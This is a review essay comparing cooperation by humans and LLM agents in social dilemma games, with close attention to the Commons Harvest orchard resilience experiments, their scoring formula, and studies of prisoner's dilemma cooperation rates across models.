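# Cooperation gaps between humans and LLM agents in social dilemmas: evidence and explanations

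## Social dilemmas, LLM agents and how people sustain cooperation

A social dilemma is a situation in which each member of a group gains by taking more or giving less, but all lose if everyone does so. Fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation water are the classic cases. A fishing boat earns more by catching more fish, for example, but too much fishing destroys the stock. Economists and psychologists have studied such situations since the 1950s by having volunteers play small games, usually for real money. More recently, researchers have run the same games with large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, as the players. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) gives a practical reason to do so: teams of LLMs already work on joint projects under shared limits on computer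 time and credit, where individual and common interests conflict in the same way.

Whether LLMs cooperate as well as people do depends a good deal on the game, and on what one takes "as well" to mean.

### Four games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With a common set of payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is the best response to either choice, meaning the action that earns a player the most given what the others do, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators. Playing repeatedly with the same partner changes the incentives, because a player can answer defection with defection in the next round.

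The public goods game extends the problem to a group. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000), four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including the one who gave it. A player who gives g tokens therefore earns 20 − g + 0.4 × (total contributions). Each token given costs the giver a net 0.6 tokens but returns 1.6 to the group.

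A common-pool resource, or commons, is a shared, regrowing stock that anyone in the group can harvest and that can run out. Kumar and colleagues use a simplified version in which ten players share a pool of 100 tokens and each takes between 0 and 10. Whatever remains triples in value, to represent regrowth, and the ten players split it evenly. A token is worth 1 to the player who takes it and 3 to the group if it stays in the pool.

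The collective-risk dilemma is about avoiding a loss. Kumar and colleagues have ten players give between 0 and 10 tokens in each of ten rounds, toward a target of 100. If the group reaches the target, everyone keeps what they have saved. If it falls short, there is a 50 percent chance that everyone loses everything. Suppose each player receives 10 tokens a round. One player's earnings in the four games then come out as follows:

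| Game | Everyone cooperates | Nobody cooperates | Only this player defects | Only this player cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Public goods game, one round | 32 | 20 | 44 | 8 |
| Commons, one round | 30 | 10 | 37 | 3 |
| Collective-risk dilemma, average over ten rounds | 90 | 50 | 50, or 100 if the others make up the shortfall | 45 |

The collective-risk dilemma differs from the other games, in which a selfish player should defect in a single round whatever the others do. A selfish player whose 10 tokens would bring the group to its target does better to give them, ending with a certain 90 instead of an average of 50. If the chance of loss were only 10 percent, keeping everything would also be worth 90 on average, and the player would have no selfish reason to give. A sensible player therefore has to track both the risk and the group's running total.

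### What an LLM agent is

A language model takes in text and returns text, but by itself it keeps no record between calls and cannot act in a game. An LLM agent is a language model wrapped in a program that feeds it observations and carries out the actions it chooses. For token games, this program can be simple. Kumar and colleagues give each model a prompt with the rules, the payoffs and its group, then read its decision from an answer in a fixed format.

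Games with a map, moving players and many time steps need more machinery. For these, researchers have borrowed the "generative agents" design, which Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built to run a simulated town of 25 characters on the ChatGPT model of the time. It works in a loop:

1. Observe. The program turns whatever is near the character into plain sentences, such as a note that the refrigerator is empty.
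2. Store. Each sentence goes into the memory stream, a log that also holds the time of the event and the time of its last use.
3. Retrieve. The log soon outgrows what the model can take in at once, so the program scores every memory. Recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the memory was last in use. Importance is the model's own rating, from 1 for brushing teeth to 10 for a break-up. Relevance is closeness in meaning to the present situation. The program scales all three to run from 0 to 1, adds them up, and puts the top memories into the prompt.
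4. Reflect. Once the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150 (two or three times per game day), the program shows the model its latest 100 records and prompts it for three questions they could answer. It then collects the memories that bear on each question and prompts for general insights, with the supporting records cited. The insights go back into the log and can feed later ones.
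5. Plan. The model drafts the day in broad strokes, then breaks it into hours and finally into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes.
6. Act. At each time step the model either keeps to the plan or reacts to something new, and the program turns its sentence into movement on the map.

The reflection module is supposed to turn experience into lessons. Park and colleagues illustrate it with a student character who has to name one acquaintance to spend an hour with. The agent picks the dormitory neighbour it passes most often when it works from raw observations, but picks a fellow researcher who shares an interest with the character when its log includes reflections.

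To test each part of their agents' design, Park and colleagues interviewed agents with and without access to observations, plans and reflections, and had 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were. Each part made the answers more believable. But an agent can be believable and still exhaust a shared resource. The errors they report most often, failing to retrieve the right memory and embellishing what was there, would also cause problems in a game where past rounds matter.

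Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, applied the design to a commons where players walk around an orchard and apples regrow only near other apples. They first considered giving the models the map as a grid of symbols, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble reasoning about positions in it. Their program instead describes each object in a sentence with coordinates and gives the agent the ten observations nearest to it. These sentences are the agent's only information about the state of the orchard. The agent can then go to a position, explore, stay put or briefly immobilise another player. Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, used the same design to compare GPT-4 agents with groups of people in a disrupted orchard. The course text *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)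 still teaches the design's memory stream, retrieval and reflection.

### How people fare in the laboratory

People contribute fairly generously at the start of public goods games, but most eventually stop. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve experiments in which players could not punish one another. Average contributions were between 40 and 60 percent of the endowment in the opening rounds, but 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the final round. Contributions also declined among Fehr and Gächter's own student volunteers in Zurich. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, contributions averaged 3.7 of 20 tokens and ended at 1.9. Groups that stayed together averaged 7.5 tokens, but their contributions had fallen to 3.2 by the tenth round.

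Pure selfishness cannot explain this pattern, since selfish players would give nothing from the start. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) offer a better explanation in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*. They asked 44 students to state how much they would give for every possible average contribution of the other three players. The students played the game only once, so nobody could give to build a reputation. Half of them were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30 percent gave nothing, whatever the others contributed. Another 14 percent roughly matched the others up to about half the endowment, then gave less as the others gave more.

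Only four of the 44 students matched the others exactly, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others. That is enough to undermine cooperation in a group. If everyone gave nine tenths of the previous round's average, a group starting at 10 tokens would be below 4 by the tenth round, and a few free riders would speed up the decline. The sample was small, but Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, later traced the decline to the same imperfect matching.

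Punishment can stop contributions from declining. Fehr and Gächter let players see each member's contribution and then pay for punishment points, each of which cut another player's earnings by 10 percent. A selfish player would never pay to punish someone they are unlikely to meet again, yet many participants did. With punishment, average contributions rose from 3.7 to 11.5 tokens in the reshuffled groups and from 7.5 to 17.0 in the fixed groups, where 82.5 percent of players contributed all their tokens in the last round. But fixed groups earned more than they had without punishment only from the fourth round on, and reshuffled groups only in the last two rounds.

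Punishment alone did not sustain cooperation in a commons that changed in real time. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010) had 33 groups of five people collect tokens from a shared screen over four-minute periods. The screen started with 210 tokens, and the rate at which new ones grew depended on how densely the remaining ones stood. A group that held back could harvest about 665 tokens in a period. Groups that began without being able to talk or punish emptied the screen in about 90 seconds, and they did it faster in the second and third periods than in the first.

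Text chat before each period raised the harvest by about 92 tokens on a base of roughly 298. Groups used it to agree on when and where to harvest, and often agreed to leave the tokens alone for a set time. Groups that had talked for three periods kept most of the benefit after the chat closed. But Janssen and colleagues estimate that groups that could talk only from the fourth period on harvested about 410 to 440 tokens, at most two thirds of what was possible.

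Punishment without talk did not raise the harvest, and where players had punished each other despite being able to talk, cooperation fell once both options were removed. Janssen and colleagues suggest that in such a complicated setting, players fined without explanation can't be sure why. They might have gone too fast, taken too much or harvested in the wrong place. In the public goods game, players choose only how much to contribute, and Fehr and Gächter found that punished players in the fixed groups raised their contribution in the next round 89 percent of the time.

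The best overall estimate of how communication affects cooperation comes from *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010), a meta-analysis of 45 effect sizes. Communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations, which is large for a behavioural experiment. The effect was much larger for face-to-face discussion (1.21) than for written messages (0.46). Since LLM agents normally exchange text, the figure for written messages is the fairer comparison for them.

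One thing people may lose when they communicate in writing is the chance to judge the other person. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, found that face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and they attributed roughly 74 percent of that increase to players judging how cooperative their opponent was and acting on it. But *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* found that, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma among strangers, some forms of public statement did not increase cooperation, and letting players publicly commit to an action reduced it.

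### Three meanings of "gap"

A claim that LLM agents cooperate worse than people can refer to three different things, and the answer is not the same for each.

A cooperation gap can mean a lower level of cooperation, such as fewer tokens given or fewer rounds in which a player cooperates. Measuring it requires a human baseline from the same or an equivalent game, and that baseline is often low. A program that put 10 tokens into the project every round, without understanding the game, would give nearly three times as much as the reshuffled Zurich groups without punishment. In many simple games, LLM agents match or exceed people on this measure.

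A cooperation gap can also mean a weaker response to changed conditions. The measure is then how much the same player's behavior changes, such as the change in giving when partners turn selfish or when the risk of loss rises from 10 to 90 percent. The program that always gives 10 tokens scores zero. LLM agents tend to look less responsive than people, although a weak response can keep cooperation high, because conditional cooperation lowers giving in human groups once a few members free ride.

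Finally, a cooperation gap can mean poorer recovery after a disruption, an event outside normal play that threatens the group's welfare, such as a sudden loss of resources or a greedy newcomer. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues call the ability to resist, recover from and adapt to such events cooperative resilience. A group with a good average level of cooperation may still lack it. Where regrowth depends on how much is left, a harvest that a full stock can sustain may wipe out the stock after a shock has halved it, so the group has to notice the loss and cut back together. In their orchard experiment, groups of people did this better than groups of GPT-4 agents, whether or not the players could talk.

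## People and GPT-4 agents in the same disrupted commons

Researchers often compare new results from LLM agents with old results from people. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested both themselves. They put groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents in the same orchard, with the same greedy intruder and sudden losses of apples, and scored them with the same formula. People scored much higher. It is harder to tell whether they were better at recovering from shocks or just better at looking after an orchard.

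### The orchard and its disruptions

The game is Commons Harvest, a scenario in Melting Pot, which is a suite of small simulated worlds for studying groups of artificial agents. Players walk around a map with six apple trees and up to 64 apples, and each aims to eat as many as possible. At each time step, an eaten apple may grow back, with a probability that depends on how many apples are left on the same tree. A tree with no apples left disappears for good.

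That last rule creates the dilemma. Suppose two players stand by a tree with one apple left. If both leave it, the tree can recover and feed them for the rest of the game. If either eats it, that player gains one apple and everyone loses the tree. A player who expects the other to take the apple has no selfish reason to hold back, so a tree can die even though both players would rather keep it. In the research group's earlier versions of the game, players could guard a tree, crudely, by firing a beam that immobilised others or moved them away from the apples.

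Each game combines two kinds of disruption. A simple bot that harvests without restraint stays in the orchard for the whole game, and the game also deletes apples at random once, twice or three times. In each deletion, every apple has a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 probability of disappearing, depending on the scenario. The three probabilities and three frequencies give nine scenarios.

The table gives a rough idea of how much these differ by showing how many of the 64 apples the shocks would leave on average if nobody ate any and none grew back.

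| Number of shocks | Removal probability 0.3 | Removal probability 0.5 | Removal probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45 | 32 | 19 |
| Two | 31 | 16 | 6 |
| Three | 22 | 8 | 2 |

In a real game, regrowth between shocks reduces the damage, while the players and the bot add to it. A full tree has about eleven apples, and a single shock at 0.7 leaves it with about three. When the research group first used these shocks, in 2024, the program always left at least one apple on each tree, so a tree could die only if someone ate its last apple.

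Groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents played these scenarios in games of 250 time steps. Some groups of each kind could send messages among themselves, and others could not. The agents used the generative agents design. The main text does not give the number of participants or groups, so the human scores may come from only a handful of people.

### How the score works

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, had already developed a measure of cooperative resilience for groups of people, machines or both. Their definition covers anticipating, preparing for, resisting and recovering from disruptions, as well as transforming in response to them. They included transformation so that the measure would reflect learning, with a group that copes better with each new shock scoring higher than one that copes worse.

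The calculation starts from indicators of collective well-being. For the orchard there are four:

- the number of apples per player
- the number of living trees per player
- how equally the players have shared the apples eaten so far, based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality
- how hungry the group is, which depends on how long players go between apples

Higher values must mean better outcomes for every indicator, so in 2025 the research group reported satiation instead of hunger. Each indicator is then plotted over time as two curves, with the reference curve showing its development without disruption and the performance curve showing its development with disruption.

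The score for one indicator and one shock compares the two curves over two phases. The failure phase runs from the shock to the low point of the performance curve. The recovery phase runs from the low point to the end of the period under study. If the shock comes at time t, the failure phase lasts a steps and the recovery phase lasts b steps, then

score = (t + F × a + G × b) / (t + a + b)

The failure profile, F, is the area under the performance curve during the failure phase divided by the area under the reference curve over the same steps. The recovery profile, G, is the same ratio for the recovery phase. A profile of 1 means the group did as well as the reference, and a profile above 1 means it did better. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues (2024) adapted this formula from a measure that Ayyub (2014) developed for disasters such as earthquakes and floods in *Systems Resilience for Multihazard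 Environments*.

Suppose a shock hits at step 100, the indicator reaches its low point at step 150 and the game ends at step 250. The indicator averages 0.6 of its reference between the shock and the low point, and 0.8 of it afterwards. The 100 steps before the shock count in full, the next 50 count for 0.6 each and the last 100 count for 0.8 each. The score is (100 + 30 + 80) / 250 = 0.84.

The time before the shock counts in full, so even a group that collapses completely scores above zero. A group that lost everything at step 100 and never recovered would score 100/250 = 0.40, and the same collapse at step 200 would score 0.80. People and agents in the same scenario face the same timing, so this doesn't bias the comparison between them, but it makes scores from scenarios with different timing hard to compare.

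When there are several shocks, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues (2024) combine the scores two at a time, multiplying the average of the two scores by 1 plus the change from the first to the second. A group that scores 0.6 on one shock and 0.8 on the next gets 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, while the reverse order gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. They limit the result to between 0 and 1. The multiplier is how the measure accounts for learning, and it has a large effect. The 2025 text does not mention this rule, so it is unclear whether the scores for two and three shocks include the bonus for improvement.

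The last step combines the four indicators with a harmonic mean, which gives low values more weight than an ordinary average does. If three indicators score 0.9 and one scores 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.75 but the harmonic mean is 0.60. A group therefore can't make up for starving its members by having plenty of apples on the trees. Janssen and colleagues judged groups in their token-harvesting experiments by how much the groups collected. In the orchard, total harvest is not one of the four indicators, and two of them measure what is left standing.

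The 2025 paper defines the failure and recovery profiles as integrals over time but does not divide them by the length of the phase, as it should. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) prints them the same way. Without that division, a group that the shock did not affect would have a failure profile of 50 and a recovery profile of 100 in the example above. Its score would be (100 + 50 × 50 + 100 × 100) / 250 = 50.4, when it should be 1. The group with profiles of 0.6 and 0.8 would score 38.4.

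The published scores can't have come from the formula as printed. Under that formula, with the timing in the example, a score of 0.79 would mean the group had lost more than 99 percent of every indicator, but groups with scores around that level still had living trees and apples. The calculation must have included some division that the printed formula leaves out. The 2024 version is the one to use for interpreting the results because it gives undisturbed play a score of 1, as the definition requires.

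Small differences could still remain, because dividing the printed integral by the length of the phase gives the average of the step-by-step ratios, while the 2024 version divides one total by another. Suppose the reference is 60 apples in the first half of a phase and 20 in the second, and the group has 30 and then 20. The average ratio is 0.75, but the ratio of the totals is 0.63. The choice matters most when the reference curve changes a lot, as it may when players steadily deplete an orchard.

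### People kept the orchard alive and the agents emptied it

People scored high whether or not they could talk, and the groups that could talk scored highest. The GPT-4 agents' scores fell sharply when they could not talk, and were still lower than people's when they could.

People also usually left the last apples alone and finished the game with trees still growing, while the agents tended to eat everything, and their orchards collapsed before step 250. This is the most useful result in the experiment because anyone can check whether apples are left at the end without relying on the formula.

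It also qualifies the agents' gain from talking, because a group can raise its score by emptying the orchard later. Suppose again that a shock comes at step 100, and that an indicator then averages 0.6 of its reference until the orchard is empty. If that happens at step 150, the score is (100 + 30 + 0) / 250 = 0.52. If it happens at step 200, the score is (100 + 60 + 0) / 250 = 0.64. The group does better in the second case because its members eat for another 50 steps, but the orchard still collapses. The agent groups tended to run out of apples by the end, so talking may have delayed collapse more often than it prevented it.

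Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think people gained less from talking because they already coordinated well without it. That is plausible, but such good coordination is surprising given earlier experiments. In the token game of Janssen and colleagues, groups that could neither talk nor punish quickly emptied the screen of tokens. In this study, people who couldn't exchange messages kept trees alive despite a bot that never stopped eating.

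The orchard may be easier for people to manage than the token game. Its trees are separate and countable, and a player can see when one is about to die. "Leave the last apple" is an obvious rule that players can follow without discussion. In the token game, the best harvest required a group to let the whole screen fill up and then agree on when to start, which is hard without talking. If the orchard is easier, the experiment compares agents with people in a setting that suits people well. The agents' failure would then be more striking, because the rule they needed was so simple, but the size of the gap would be weak evidence about commons where people struggle too.

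### A longer game for people only

The first series left open whether people had found a sustainable way to harvest or would have run out of apples a little later. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues reran the nine scenarios with slower regrowth and games of 1,000 steps, four times as long as before. Only people took part, because the agent groups had already emptied the easier orchard within 250 steps.

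Without messages, people still scored high in almost every scenario. Their scores dropped noticeably only with three shocks at a removal probability of 0.3, the mildest of the three-shock scenarios, and rose again when the shocks got worse. With messages, every score was above 0.79, and scores varied less between scenarios. Messaging did not help in every scenario, but it helped most in the harsher ones.

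These scores came with considerable damage. When people played, about a quarter of the apples and 60 percent of the trees were left at the end, on average. That is roughly 16 apples on three or four trees, or four to five apples per surviving tree, so those trees could still regrow. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues infer that participants tried to keep at least one apple on every tree. That reading fits the numbers, but more than two of the six trees were lost on average, and the totals don't show whether the participants or the bot ate the last apples on those.

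Talking made almost no difference to how many apples and trees survived, but equality and satiation were slightly lower in the groups that could talk. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that these groups may have identified the bot as the problem and worked together to keep it away from the apples. If the bot counts as a member of the group, shutting it out makes the group less equal and less well fed on average. Recalculating both indicators for the people alone would be a simple way to check this explanation.

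The long series makes it much harder to argue that people were only slower to destroy the orchard, but it can't measure a gap because it has no comparison group. GPT-4 agents would very probably have failed in the harsher orchard, but a simple program that harvests freely and never takes a tree's last apple would have been an easy and useful comparison. If four copies of that program had scored about 0.8 alongside the bot, the human result would reflect one good rule. If they had scored much lower, people must have been doing something more, such as guarding trees or cutting back after a shock.

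### One reference curve for everyone

The experiment's scores can't establish on their own that GPT-4 agents are worse than people at recovering from shocks. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues measured people and agents against the same reference curve, so a group that manages the orchard badly without shocks will fall short of that curve even if shocks affect it no more than anyone else.

To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose the common reference is 40 apples. People average 40 apples without shocks and 32 with them, while agents average 20 and 16, respectively.

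| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Apples without shocks | 40 | 20 |
| Apples with shocks | 32 | 16 |
| Profile against the group's own undisturbed play | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Profile against the common reference | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Shocks cost both groups a fifth of their apples, so they are equally good at withstanding them. Yet the agents get half the profile that people get. The reason is that a profile against a common reference is the product of two ratios:

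(group with shocks / common reference) = (group without shocks / common reference) × (group with shocks / group without shocks)

The ratio of undisturbed play to the reference measures ordinary harvesting skill. The ratio of disrupted to undisturbed play measures how well the group copes with shocks. The agents in the example score 0.5 on the first and 0.8 on the second, which multiply to 0.4, and the whole gap comes from ordinary skill. The published score could equally come from agents who harvest sensibly until a shock and then fail to adjust.

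In 2024, the researchers had instead compared each system with its own undisturbed play. That isolates the effect of the shocks, but a group that does poorly without shocks has less to lose. If a group always empties the orchard, its reference is zero apples and the ratio is undefined. GPT-4 agents come close to this, so a common reference is a reasonable choice, though reporting both versions would have been better.

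The permanent bot is also a disruption, and it is present in all nine scenarios. Finding out what people do better would require running both kinds of group in three conditions: an orchard with no disruption, one with only the bot, and one with the bot and the shocks. Comparing the groups' results across these conditions would show how much of the gap comes from everyday harvesting, from the bot and from the shocks.

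Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 agents with agents they had trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The trained agents had practised in the orchard for 1.28 million steps, with a reward of 1 for each apple they ate, while the GPT-4 agents had no practice. Both kinds then went through nine scenarios of apple removal, with the same numbers of shocks and the same three probabilities as in the 2025 study.

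Resilience generally fell as shocks became stronger or more frequent, and it fell more for the GPT-4 agents. Each system was compared with its own undisturbed play, so poor everyday harvesting can't simply explain the larger drop. This suggests that GPT-4 agents have trouble with sudden losses. But GPT-4 agents scored higher with three medium shocks than with two, and the trained agents scored higher with three mild shocks than with two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues (2024) attribute these exceptions to the bonus for improving between shocks, though chance may also have played a part, since each plotted curve averages only five games.

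The order was reversed with greedy bots, and GPT-4 agents had the higher resilience score in all three scenarios. In each, two bots entered the orchard early in the game and left after a set time, which varied by scenario. After the bots left, the trained agents kept harvesting as before, while the GPT-4 agents' apple consumption moved back toward normal. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues (2024) interpret this as social adaptation, but part of the change may have happened simply because fewer apples disappear once two greedy bots leave.

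In 2024, GPT-4 agents had been comparatively good at returning to normal after an intruder left, but the bot in the 2025 experiment never left, so they had no chance to do this. A group facing a permanent bot has to spend the whole game containing it or harvesting less to make up for it. The 2025 result is therefore evidence about lasting pressure combined with sudden losses, and it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that the same kind of agent can recover from a temporary intrusion.

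### Other differences between the players

People and agents faced the same trees, bot and shocks, but their conditions differed in other ways, including practice. The participants played the nine scenarios in order, from a single mild shock to three severe ones, so they had already played eight games when they reached the harshest scenario. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people adapted their strategies along the way.

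This makes it hard to separate how well people cope with severe shocks from how much they had learned. It may also explain why their scores in the long series rose again as conditions got worse. Randomizing the order of scenarios would have solved the problem. A fair comparison would also require either agents that carry their memories from one game to the next or new human players for each scenario.

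People and agents also received different information. The agents read about the orchard in text. In the version by Mosquera and colleagues, the description of a tree includes only the apples within view, with a warning that there may be more elsewhere, so an agent can't always tell whether it is about to eat the tree's last apple. In the 2024 setup, each GPT-4 agent also carried out a whole plan before the next one moved, so others could react only after the apples were gone. People wrote their messages in Spanish and the agents wrote theirs in English, though both mainly reported what they saw.

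The result is valid despite these differences. A person with a screen and an LLM with a text feed are both realistic players, and the experiment shows whether this particular agent can look after an orchard. But the differences affect how to explain the result. If better descriptions or a faster turn order would have saved the trees, the fault lies in the program around the model, and GPT-4 itself may understand the dilemma well.

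Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues summarise the remaining apples and trees, equality and satiation as means and standard deviations across the nine scenarios, without a significance test. The standard deviations show how much results varied between scenarios, but not how much they would vary with a different group of people, which readers need to know before generalising about the size of the gap.

Even if people had beaten the agents in all nine scenarios, the results would not be independent, because members of one group learn from one another and share habits, and a single careful player who guards the trees could raise the score in every game. The relevant sample size is the number of groups. The contrast between orchards that survived and orchards that did not is large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the exact difference in scores deserves little weight.

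### Beyond GPT-4

The experiment tested only GPT-4, in one agent design. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and several generations of models have followed it. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that the weaknesses they observed are not necessarily specific to GPT-4 and may affect other agents that rely on planning, reflection and memory.

The retrieval errors that Park and colleagues reported could hamper any agent of this design, however well the model reasons. But LLM agents have also failed in other shared-resource simulations. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies LLM groups that overuse a common energy supply, and it cites earlier work in which most groups of LLM agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. That earlier work used a different game and a range of models, so the failure is not limited to GPT-4 or to harvesting apples.

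But the model clearly makes a difference too. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* repeated that earlier work, largely reproduced its findings about larger and smaller models, and then added models trained to reason at length before answering, which did better than their ordinary counterparts. If the agent design were the main obstacle, swapping the model should have changed little. The orchard is harder in some respects, since players have to move around a map and deal with a bot, so an improvement in one commons doesn't guarantee an improvement in the other. Still, the reasoning models' results make the 2025 scores a poor guide to how agents built on current models would do.

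As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the same scenarios with newer models. In their 2026 follow-up, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used the resilience score to train agents. They recorded games between two reinforcement-learning agents who shared a single tree with 16 apples, ranked the games by resilience, and inferred a reward from the ranking that would favour the more resilient ones. Agents trained on a mixture of this reward and the usual reward for eating apples exhausted the tree less often and held up better under disruption. This shows that the score can guide training toward more sustainable harvesting, but the agents were not language models, and the comparison did not include people.

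Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also call for experiments in which people and LLM agents share an orchard, and no published study appears to have done that either. Averaging the scores of all-human and all-agent groups can't predict the result, because a few careful people might protect enough trees for everyone, or they might give up once they see the agents eating the last apples, as conditional cooperators do in public goods games. The nearest evidence comes from a game in which groups try to agree on how to describe things. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the proportion of LLM agents in these groups and found that the outcome did not shift steadily in one direction as the proportion rose.

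## Two-player and network games: how often agents cooperate and what they respond to

The orchard experiment tested whether groups held up under pressure. Most researchers who compare people with LLM agents use much simpler games, usually a prisoner's dilemma with two players or a network of neighbours, and take the human results from earlier experiments.

These games can measure how much players cooperate and how that changes with the partner, the stakes or the length of the game. They can't show how well a group recovers from a disruption, because the players share nothing that a shock could destroy. Two players who stop cooperating in round 5 can start again in round 6 and lose only a few points.

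### Agents often cooperate more than people

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed fifteen comparisons of people and LLMs in strategic games. In most, the models were fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to the choices that game theory recommends. The main exception was Akata and colleagues' finding that models did worse in games where two players have to coordinate on one of several good outcomes.

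The review is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size. Teo worked largely from abstracts, two of the fifteen studies had no human participants, and only one gave firm cooperation rates for both people and an LLM. In that study, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of single-round prisoner's dilemmas and people in 37 percent.

That result also counts against Teo's own explanation that LLMs reproduce the textbook solution to a well-known game, while people deviate from it because their reasoning is limited. The textbook solution to a single-round prisoner's dilemma is to defect, so a model that reproduced it would cooperate less than people. GPT-3.5 instead cooperated nearly twice as often as people did.

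*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against a program that cooperated with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people had in earlier experiments. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 percent of the time unless the program always cooperated.

The comparison with people is loose because the people in those earlier experiments played against each other, while the models played against a partner that chose at random. A player can't influence a random partner's next move, so defecting always earns more, and Llama 3 came closest to this best response. It is hard to tell whether the other two models were "nicer" or just slower to work out that their partner was choosing at random.

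Fontana and colleagues also found that the amount of game history in the prompt could change whether a model cooperated. Against a partner that always defected, Llama 2 switched to defecting within about ten rounds. It kept defecting when its prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but with the full history it gradually returned to cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. A researcher who tested only the full-history prompt might have concluded that Llama 2 forgives a partner no matter how often it defects.

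Newer models differ so much that we can no longer say LLMs in general cooperate more than people. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, with the usual human figure of 37 percent near the middle. The trend over time also varied by developer. Cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent among Google's Flash models.

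These rates are hard to compare with the human figure, which comes from single-round games. Affonso's models mostly played ten rounds, so they could reward and punish their opponents. The most capable models played only against fixed programs, while the cheaper ones also played against each other.

An agent's overall cooperation rate can depend heavily on its opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate about 71 percent of the time against opponents who cooperated in three quarters of rounds. Against opponents who cooperated in one third of rounds, it would cooperate only about 34 percent of the time and look slightly less cooperative than people.

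The last round is more informative because no later round remains in which a player could be rewarded or punished. People cooperate in roughly 10 to 20 percent of final rounds, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 57 percent. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine but never in round ten, so it evidently took the end of the game into account. Claude Opus 4.6 may have a general disposition to cooperate, or it may not have applied the same reasoning. Affonso acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

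### How likely the game is to continue

People cooperate more when they expect to meet the same partner again. Pedro Dal Bó showed this in a 2005 experiment in which some participants played a fixed number of rounds, while for others a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated the experiment with six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how often each group cooperated.

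| Length of the game | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent chance of another round | 9.2% | 33.3% |
| 50 percent chance of another round | 27.4% | 38.4% |
| 75 percent chance of another round | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| Exactly one round | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Exactly two rounds | 10.1% | 21.4% |
| Exactly four rounds | 21.4% | 24.0% |

The step from 50 to 75 percent is the most interesting one, because it changes what a selfish player should do. Each player gets 65 points if both cooperate and 35 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 100. Suppose your partner will cooperate until you defect, and then defect forever. Defecting now gains you 35 points in this round and costs you 30 in every later round. If the chance of another round is d, the expected number of later rounds is d / (1 − d), so cooperating pays when

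30 × d / (1 − d) ≥ 35

This requires d to be at least 0.54, so defecting earns more at 50 percent but not at 75 percent. People cooperated about ten percentage points more often at 75 percent than at 50 percent, but the models did not.

Some of the six models could have responded even if the average doesn't show it. Claude 3.5 cooperated in nearly every round of the games with a random ending, and DeepSeek-R1 in almost none, so neither had much room to change. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had plenty of room, but both cooperated less at 75 percent than at 50. Only Claude 3.7 cooperated more, by less than one point.

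The models cooperated twice as often when told that a game had a 0 percent chance of continuing as when told that it lasted exactly one round, although the two games are the same. Claude 3.5's cooperation rate rose from 37.5 percent in the one-round version to 100 percent in the other. People treated the two versions alike. Zheng and colleagues suggest that any mention of future rounds in the prompt encourages models to cooperate, even if the prompt rules those rounds out.

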